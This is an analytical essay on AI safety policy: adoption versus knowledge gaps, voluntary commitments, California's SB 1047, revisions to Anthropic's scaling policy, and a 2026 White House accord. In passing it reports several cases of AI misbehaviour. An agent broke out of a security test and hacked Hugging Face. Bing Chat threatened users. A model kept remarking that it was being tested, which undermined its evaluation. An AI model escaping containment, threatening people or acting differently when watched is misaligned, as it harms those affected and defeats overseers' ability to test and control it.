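# Who benefits from calling AI safety unapplied, and who from calling it unsolved

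## What the two claims say, and what each speaker gains

Public argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on two claims about the state of safety work. The adoption-gap claim is that researchers already know useful safety measures but developers apply them too little or unevenly. The knowledge-gap claim is that the methods needed to make advanced AI safe, or to show that it is safe, do not yet exist. Both mostly concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each claim benefits some speakers more than others, so people on every side suspect their opponents of choosing a claim out of self-interest.

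Analysts use the labels "knowledge gap" and "adoption gap", but the people who write the letters and bills seldom do. A legislator is more likely to complain that companies cut corners, and a company is more likely to write that the science is young. An Oxford review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), makes much the same distinction as the two labels. It sorts unsolved problems into those that lack scientific consensus, those where frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, and those where implementation falls short although experts seem to agree. The first group is the knowledge gap and the third is the adoption gap. The second fits neither neatly, because the methods exist but may not carry over to AI.

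Both claims can be true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that current tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. Which problem matters more depends on the subject. For child sexual abuse imagery, the report calls the science comparatively mature and identifies the main obstacles as standards, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove, so some research remains to be done even here. For whether a model's goals match its developer's intentions, the obstacle is the lack of a reliable test. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output referred so often to being under test that Apollo concluded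 its results could not be reliable evidence either way. Anthropic had let an outside group test the model, but nobody knew how to get a reliable answer from the tests.

Much of the evidence on adoption concerns voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The most detailed are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, these frameworks usually include capability thresholds that trigger new precautions, security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and safeguards at deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on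 watermarking and similar marks of origin and worst on securing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised outside audit exists to check whether a company follows its framework. Frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary, since California's SB 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) offer a rough way to estimate how much of the shortfall is failure to adopt. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The 36-point difference is a fair first measure of the adoption gap, because it consists of commitments that some competitor has already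 written down. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best of the peers combined would reach 75%, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest one reason is that a company can borrow governance from older industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that people are still developing.

The 46 points above the peers' best are harder to classify as unapplied or unsolved. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Making that promise requires only a contract clause, so a practice can be well known even if no company follows it. But on precautions against loss of control, the companies mostly listed open research directions. The scores are also based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

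### One set of facts, two descriptions

Suppose there are five frontier developers and one test of whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Three developers run the test before every release and two do not. Nobody knows whether a model that passes is safe, because the test covers only the routes to a weapon that its designers thought of, and a determined user may get help from the model that the testers could not.

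A speaker might say that two of the five leading developers release models without a test that their competitors routinely run. The listener can then blame those two developers and easily see a remedy, which is to require them to run the test and fine them if they refuse.

Another claim is that no existing test can establish that a model is safe to release. Under this claim, no company is delinquent, because all five are in the same position. The listener considers paying for better tests, waiting before writing this test into law, or holding back the models.

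Both descriptions are accurate, and each problem needs its own remedy. If a law makes all five companies run the test, people still won't know what a pass means, and the two companies that skip the current test may skip a better one too. Both claims can be true because a useful test only has to catch some dangerous models, which makes a fail informative even though a pass proves little. The claims conflict only if the test catches nothing, because then the two companies aren't neglecting a useful test.

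Choosing between such descriptions is framing. Most later writers start from the definition that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). To frame, on his account, is to pick out parts of a situation and "make them more salient", or easier to notice and remember, to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The sentence about the two delinquents contains all four: untested models are the problem, negligence is the cause, the companies deserve blame and compulsion is the remedy.

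Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% did. Those two wordings are logically equivalent, whereas each description of the five developers contains a fact that the other leaves out. This difference is closer to Entman's own concern, because he thought the omissions in a frame could matter as much as what it includes. He also held that people sometimes frame unconsciously, so a one-sided description is poor evidence that the speaker is dishonest.

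### Truth, belief, gain and motive

Accusations about interest usually run four questions together:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Does the speaker believe it?
3. Does the speaker gain from it?
4. Would the speaker have said it without the gain?

Suppose the chief executive of one of the three developers that run the biological test tells a committee of legislators that every company should have to run it. The example assumes that the test is useful and that two companies neglect it, so she is right about both. She very likely believes what she says, since her company paid for the test. She also gains, because the law would impose on two rivals an expense that her company already bears. A critic might call that regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends rules away from the public interest and towards its own. None of this settles whether she would have spoken up without that gain.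 Useful evidence would include whether she called for the test before her company had it, or whether she would back a harder test that her own model might fail.

A speaker uses a claim strategically when she makes it because of what it gets her. The claim may still be true, and she may still mean it. Similarly, Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety techniques to steer regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards, but they expressly decline to argue that the techniques must be ineffective. They note that a charge of pretext can depend on the company's motives, while a charge of "washing" can depend on whether its rhetoric exaggerates or hides the real effect of what it does. Framing can be subtler than either pretext or washing.

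That restraint is right, because showing that a speaker gains from a claim does not refute it. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the APA, recounts that when Western countries considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry liked to mention that such bans had Nazi origins. German researchers in the Nazi period had found that smoking harms bystanders, which is true regardless of who discovered it.

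Logicians use the term circumstantial ad hominem for an argument that casts doubt on a claim because of the speaker's self-interest. The *Fallacies* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of studies in which industrialists report that their factories pollute within legal limits. Readers may dismiss the studies as self-serving even though they may be sound. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong, nor would her courage make it right if it had cost her campaign money. People more easily forget that courage does not make a position right. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI has shown that he means it, but he still needs evidence for his warning.

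Klement grants that a belief is probably true if it came from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby cat in daylight. The case for calling a belief false because it came from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking, is much weaker. Such a process leaves the belief unsupported, but to infer that it is false one would need a process that is wrong more often than right. A developer's interest therefore greatly weakens a bare assurance that its model is safe, but does far less to weaken a published test that a rival can rerun. Interest is also a reason to ask what the speaker left out. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on the incident, so an outsider could believe everything Microsoft did publish and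 still lack important information.

### What each claim buys, and what it costs

Four kinds of speaker recur in the debate: developers, legislators, researchers and advocates (campaign groups that press for stricter rules or a halt). The incentives listed below are inferred from each speaker's position, and a particular speaker may never have acted on them.

| Speaker | Adoption gap: gain | Adoption gap: cost | Knowledge gap: gain | Knowledge gap: cost |
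|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A company that applies the known measures looks responsible beside its rivals | Its own omissions come into view, and its practice becomes a candidate for law | A reason for light or late rules, and an excuse if something goes wrong | An admission that it sells a product whose safety it cannot show |
| Legislators | A duty they can write down and a breach they can prove | A law that may freeze today's practice and reassure the public too much | Grounds for research budgets and reporting duties, or for waiting | Little that they can require, and the blame if harm comes while they wait |
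| Researchers | Influence over standards and audits | A weaker case for new money, if the answers already exist | Grants, posts and access to models | Opponents of regulation quote them |
| Advocates | A culprit with a name, and a demand that a company could meet tomorrow | The company meets the demand and carries on building | A reason to halt | A much larger demand, which makes partial measures look pointless |

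Developers have the most delicate position because they often want both gains at once. A company can say without contradiction that it applies the known measures and that the science is too young for detailed law. But the more it emphasizes its existing practice, the harder it becomes to resist codification, which would write that voluntary practice into law with penalties for breach. If it instead insists that the practice proves little, a listener may wonder why the company cites it.

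Both claims also serve more than one camp. The adoption-gap claim helps both the company that runs the test and the campaigner who wants to shame the company that doesn't. The claim of ignorance has even more uses. Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024, writing about a California safety bill called SB 1047, gave the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's own body, also starts by calling its subject "nascent", then describes what member companies do and where those practices fall short. The *Singapore Consensus* cites the same ignorance to call for faster public and private investment in research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell use it to argue for regulation, on the grounds that if the evidence is missing,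 the first rules should require evidence to be made public.

People can also use ignorance to argue for a halt, on the grounds that nobody should build a model that nobody can show is safe. A conditional version of this argument is fairly ordinary risk management. Stelling and colleagues use a standard under which a company should commit in advance to pause development or deployment whenever it cannot put the necessary controls in place.

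These speakers all say that AI safety is unsolved, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Those who use the claim to argue for delaying regulation assume that regulators must first show harm, while those who use it to argue for halting development assume that developers must first show safety. Asking for research money requires neither assumption, only the hope that the answers will arrive in time to be useful, which may be why people with such different views support it. The steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, for example, included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

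## Developers cite existing practice as proof of responsibility

When a legislator proposes mandatory safety testing, a company that already tests its models can reply that it does so without a law. OpenAI signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and cited them against a California bill in 2024. In 2025 it went further and asked the state to accept commitments made elsewhere as compliance with California's rules.

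### From a promise to a substitute for law

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety and testing from leading AI companies, including OpenAI. By August 2024 California legislators were close to a final vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety and security protocols and allowed the state's attorney general to enforce them. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on 21 August to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The company cited three agreements between governments (the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration) and its own voluntary commitments, which it said "reinforced our existing practices". Wiener replied that the bill would require companies to do what they had already promised.

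OpenAI carelessly wrote that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, but it had signed the voluntary commitments from that July. Unlike the order, those commitments had no legal force.

Existing practice was only a supporting argument in this letter. OpenAI's main objection was that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that the people who understand them work for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. It also endorsed three federal bills, which would back the new US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), widen access to research resources, and train workers. As OpenAI described them, none of the three would have required developers to test their models, so a legislator who followed its advice on all four bills would have created no new duty to test.

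In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, an industry coalition urged legislators to vote no, arguing that many of its members had signed the White House commitments and that federal guidance on testing was already on its way. But signatures from many members are weak grounds for rejecting a law that would have made the most difference to companies that had signed nothing.

The coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable care if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm". So it cited its members' safety work as a reason to trust them, and the limits of safety work as a reason not to hold them liable. These positions are compatible, since a company can promise to try without promising to succeed. But a duty of reasonable care doesn't require success either. The coalition had stronger complaints that didn't depend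 on its members' safety records, for instance that the bill could hold a developer liable for harm from a model that somebody else had modified.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, though the veto does not show that either letter persuaded him. A year later, while California was considering new rules, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies use the Code to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, and CAISI tests models for abilities that bear on national security. OpenAI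 had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to work with CAISI.

These two routes are far from equal. A statute with penalties backs the Code, while Lehane described the CAISI arrangement as a commitment to run evaluations and mentioned no duty to act on the results. Since he proposed that either route would suffice, a company could have satisfied California by agreeing to be tested, whatever the tests showed. Signing was also enough on either route, so on the plain wording of the request, a company that signed the Code and then neglected it would still have complied with California's law.

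Lehane's point about duplication was sensible. A state government cannot easily run tests that need classified information, and giving two regulators the same document in different formats raises costs without improving safety. He also wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, a company that honours the Code would have little extra safety work to do in California. The exemption would mostly spare it paperwork and scrutiny from a second enforcer, and California has good reason to want that scrutiny.

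### Why voluntary measures can stop a law

Economists have analyzed this strategy for pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that political campaigning takes the public's time and money. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether a law would add enough to justify campaigning for it. If companies have already cleaned up enough, the public doesn't campaign.

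Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public and costs 30 to campaign for. With no voluntary measures, the public campaigns, gets the law and ends with a net 70. Now suppose that companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 75. A law would add only 25, which is less than the 30 it costs to win, so nobody campaigns. The public ends with 75 instead of 70. The companies also benefit if the voluntary measures cost them less than complying with the law would have, and they keep the freedom to choose their own methods.

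In general, the public campaigns only if the value of the law, minus the value of the voluntary measures, exceeds the cost of the campaign. In this example, the smallest offer that prevents a campaign is therefore worth 70. If campaigning costs 60 instead of 30, voluntary measures worth 40 are enough. A company can prevent a law by improving its safety or by making laws harder to win, and the public gains only from the improvement.

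Maxwell and his co-authors had some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies then released fewer toxic chemicals. This supports the first half of the model, but the drop in toxic releases is not enough to establish whether the public ends up better off.

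Thomas Lyon gave the standard example in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies feared many new rules and set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member of their trade association had to accept. Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called it "the industry's franchise to operate". Lyon thought such programmes were unlikely to harm the public, because citizens who find them inadequate can still press for a law, using the resources they saved by not campaigning earlier.

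That reassurance holds only if the public notices when the measures fall short and can start a campaign about as easily as before. The last two rows of this table show what happens otherwise.

| Situation | Measures delivered | What the public thinks a law would add | Cost of a campaign | Public ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do nothing, and the public campaigns | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
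| Companies adopt measures, keep them, and outsiders can check | 75 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| Companies later cut the measures, after the campaigners have dispersed | 40 | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| Companies claim 75 and deliver 20, and nobody can check | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

When companies withdraw measures, a law becomes more valuable again, and the public would campaign for it at the original cost of 30. But rebuilding a broken coalition is expensive, and legislators may have turned to other issues. If restarting the campaign costs 65, the public accepts 40, well below the 70 it could have had at the beginning. When nobody can observe the measures, the public doesn't campaign because it believes a false claim. Secrecy also hurts honest companies, because a public that has learned to distrust such claims will campaign even against a company that does deliver 75. That company therefore has its own reason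 to want outside auditors.

The example also assumes that a campaign is sure to succeed. If it had only a one-in-five chance, it would be worth 20 on average and still cost 30, so nobody would campaign even against companies that did nothing, and companies would have no need to offer anything. On this model, voluntary measures should weaken when legislation becomes less likely.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

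Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a good place to look for this weakness. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The original policy relied on conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

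That pledge does not appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to resist most attempts by states to steal a model's weights is now among the industry-wide measures, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have good safeguards. It promises no delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it describes that kind of race in the policy as likely enough to prepare for.

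In the policy, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic added that some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that governments, which it had hoped would require the same safeguards of everyone, had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

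Anthropic also found that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the results do not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial finished. This knowledge gap undermined a commitment that others had cited as progress on adoption, because a company cannot reliably keep a promise to act at a threshold if it cannot tell when a model has reached it.

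Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without the consent of anyone outside its own structure. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose directors. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. It had already used this freedom on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed its next security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that theft by employees did not much affect the risks in question. It activated that standard the same month. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, four revisions after the one that dropped the pledge.

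Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have mistaken the old policy for a binding one, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote of the earlier policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund report that many readers still thought the pledge was firm, and they fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

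The critics mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. Breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from a regulator. A published report that admits a high risk but defends the release will probably draw less. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

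They still came to a favourable view, and their reasoning deserves weight because they started out hostile. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, they thought, it would have been tempted to understate how much risk its models added. They thought it better for the company to say openly that it would not pause, and to publish regular reports on risk, than to keep a promise that nobody expected to bind it.

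In the terms of the economic model, Anthropic's promise about future models lost value, but the measures it had already delivered, such as its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, stayed in force. For future models, the public had only the promise. Anyone who opposed a law in 2024 because developers had promised to stop at dangerous thresholds would have relied on a commitment that the leading example no longer contained 18 months later.

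It is harder to show that Anthropic wrote the policy to forestall law. A company with that motive would weaken its promises when the threat of law receded, and Anthropic does cite the political climate as a reason for the change. But Anthropic's explanation is that no government was going to make its rivals match it, which would lead it to weaken its promises at the same time. How a company treats actual bills is better evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's later law on safety frameworks, which is an odd choice for a company trying to avoid legislation. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic should press harder for regulation, given that it blames its retreat on the lack of collective action.

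### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. It came after OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent had broken out of a security test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

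- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that prevent it from hacking systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems.

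The external auditor is an improvement on a company's word alone, since unobservable measures are one of the two ways in which forestalling a law can leave the public worse off. But the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are sufficient. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to a regulator or the public, so voters learn little more than before about whether a law is still necessary.

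The accord has no legal force. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing", and that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories allowed for later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start".

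Lyon's account of environmental policy fits the accord better than the story of Responsible Care does. He distinguished programmes that an industry creates under a strong threat of legislation from voluntary programmes that a government sponsors because it cannot or will not pass a law. The Clinton administration, for instance, turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes when it gave up its proposed energy tax in 1993. Lyon warned that if companies expect a gentle voluntary programme whenever a bill fails, they have more reason to spend money on defeating bills. In 2026 the public was alarmed, but the president opposed federal legislation, so the companies could sign the accord without much fear that Congress would demand more.

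Congress was also stalled. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had told Reuters in mid-September that Congress should put safety protocols into law by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He thought a rival bipartisan draft, backed by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened. Warner and two other Democrats had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The same week, a Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate.

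The explanations that Republicans gave Reuters in September suggest that legislation stalled for reasons other than the companies' voluntary practice. Roger Williams, a representative from Texas, wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and to let companies compete and grow. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said that guardrails would take a long time to work out and that he was "for limited government". Neither argued that companies were already safe enough. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said after the White House meeting that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Of these politicians, only Trump praised self-policing, and he already opposed a federal law. The accord may have made it easier for him to refuse one, but legislation was in trouble even without the accord.

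The companies' record was also criticized that day. The New York Times reported, in Duball's summary, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before the Hugging Face hack. If that is right, OpenAI had internal controls on paper but put a deadline ahead of them, and a legal duty might have raised the penalty for doing so. By 1 October, Warner had vowed to keep pushing his bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

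### The case for letting practice come first

Developers can make a better argument than the one in the 2024 letters. Nobody in 2023 knew how to write a detailed law on frontier AI, and companies learned some of what works by trying. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It learned that it could run them at a reasonable cost. It also found that its capability thresholds were much vaguer than they had seemed. If a legislature had copied those thresholds into law with penalties, companies and regulators might now be in court arguing over whether a model had crossed one.

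This argument has some support. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require developers to have safety frameworks, and both Anthropic and its GovAI critics trace those rules to the voluntary ones. That is evidence against the idea that voluntary frameworks merely prevented legislation. But the laws adopted the least demanding part of those frameworks. Under them, a company can publish a framework with no promise to pause, and Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which leaves it free to revise the RSP.

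Lyon gives an older example of one company's practice leading to much stricter rules. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Governments had agreed only to halve production. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and observers widely credited DuPont's decision with making that possible, because it showed that substitutes were affordable. DuPont led the market in those substitutes and stood to profit, but the stricter rule was probably still good for everyone else.

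Developers that invested early can also fairly ask for credit, because a law that ignores past effort rewards companies for waiting. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5% below their 1990 level when it testified in favour of mandatory limits, and it wanted the law to count those cuts. This credit is useful only if a law passes, so companies that acted early have a reason to support one.

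Lehane's request to California resembles Alcoa's, but Alcoa wanted credit for a measured reduction, while OpenAI wanted it for signing an agreement. Even when reductions are measured, companies can abuse the system by claiming credit for things they would have done anyway. A state could meet the reasonable part of OpenAI's request by accepting a safety report the company had already filed in Brussels, while keeping the power to fine the company if the report proved false or the company did not follow it.

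## Immature science as a reason to limit or postpone rules

Opponents of SB 1047 also argued that AI safety was too young a science to write into law. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. SB 1047 would tie legal duties to tests and standards for dangerous models.
2. Those tests and standards are undeveloped.
3. A law tied to undeveloped tests would misfire, by punishing careful companies, clearing dangerous models or locking in poor practice.
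4. The legislature should therefore wait, or prescribe less.

Few people in the debate disputed that the tests were undeveloped. Anthropic agreed but ended up leaning towards the bill. The argument rests mostly on the claim that a law relying on such tests would not work as intended, and that depends on what the law uses them for.

Suppose developers run the test of whether a model helps with biological weapons on 20 models, four of which are dangerous. The test flags two of the dangerous models and, by mistake, four of the 16 harmless ones.

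| What the law requires | What happens with this test |
|---|---|
| No release of a flagged model | Two dangerous models and four harmless ones stay off the market, and two dangerous ones go on sale with a pass |
| Run the test and publish the result | Researchers get 20 results that they can later compare with what the models did |
| Write a safety plan and follow it | Each company can replace the test when a better one appears, but it can also write a weak plan |
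| Pay for a catastrophe that the company's carelessness helped to cause | The test matters only as evidence of whether the company took care |

A weak test most undermines the case for the law that forbids release. Even against that law, critics must show more than that the test is weak, because without the law all four dangerous models might go on sale instead of two. Whether stopping two dangerous models is worth losing four harmless ones depends on how much harm the dangerous ones would do, and better tests alone would not settle that.

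### Doubts about the danger and doubts about the remedy

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, urged the California legislature in a letter of 7 August 2024 to set SB 1047 aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Developers had no standardised test that could reliably show whether a model might cause the "critical harm" for which the bill would hold them liable.

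In the next paragraph she made a different claim, that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She thought the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. So she did not oppose all AI regulation, but she wanted legislators to hold off on regulating the risk of mass casualties for now.

Better tests would resolve Lofgren's doubt about the remedy, but only signs of danger would resolve her doubt about the risk. The first doubt also weakens the second, because if no test reliably detects dangerous models, there would be little evidence of danger whether or not the models are dangerous. Lofgren could reply that nobody had died either, but the absence of deaths in 2024 would not show that later models were safe if Anthropic was right. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the legislature that most existing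 models could not yet do such harm and that models in the near future very likely could.

Lofgren also overstated how far the bill relied on missing standards. She wrote that it required companies to adhere to guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance did not yet exist. When she and seven other House members from California repeated the point to Newsom, the bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July. These supporters had an interest in the bill, but Anthropic, then a critic, also described a weaker duty to "consider" guidance that state agencies had yet to write.

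The legislature amended the bill heavily in mid-August, but Lofgren's view barely changed. On 19 August, she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", so no evidence supported such a restrictive law. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) nevertheless praised the new duty to report publicly, because it would reveal more about the models' "true risks", and supported the whistleblower protections. By their own reasoning, ignorance was a reason to keep those parts. They still opposed the whole bill, partly because they thought Congress should handle the matter. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported Wiener's earlier reply to that argument, that Congress had passed almost no major technology regulation in decades.

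Lofgren had her own reasons to oppose the bill. She represented San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and said she feared for California's innovation economy. She had also followed the subject for years. Her committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus, and its staff included scientists and engineers.

Business groups made the same argument. On 30 August the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that it assumed there were standards for measuring the risk of misuse and error, which was "simply not the case" (SIIA, 2024). They wanted to leave that work to NIST's AI Safety Institute, with which leading companies were already cooperating. They also claimed that the bill would force developers to foresee and prevent every possible misuse, although a duty of reasonable care does not require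 that.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the bill's requirements "premature" without saying which tests or standards were missing. Most of the letter concerned economic growth, small businesses and open-source models (models that anyone can download and modify). It cited Lofgren and another Democrat, Ro Khanna, for support. The two trade associations also linked to the House members' letter. The business groups were thus partly citing a few members of Congress, though a legislator who received all these letters might have thought that several bodies had examined the science separately.

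Some academics made the case themselves. CalChamber publicised a statement against the bill by faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at the University of California, Stanford and the University of Southern California, who complained of the "unscientific nature" of forecasting AI risks and assessing capabilities. These academics also had something to lose, because they feared that developers would stop releasing the open models they used in their research.

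In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wrote that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he objected mainly to which models the bill targeted. It selected models by cost and computing power, so it would have missed small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, while imposing strict standards on large ones even for basic functions. The danger of small models is a reason to widen a law and has little to do with how well anyone can test them.

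Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Since he also wanted evidence before a law was adopted, that evidence would have to include more than past disasters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes this broader view of evidence, which includes predictions, models, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

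### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic wrote about the bill twice. In its letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. As written, the bill would have let the state sue a company whose safety plan fell short of certain standards, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that such enforcement suits a mature industry, while best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research".

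Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic cited this experience, called such plans "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. This account is better evidence than the other letters' general remarks about infancy, because it describes a particular attempt to write rules and how it went wrong.

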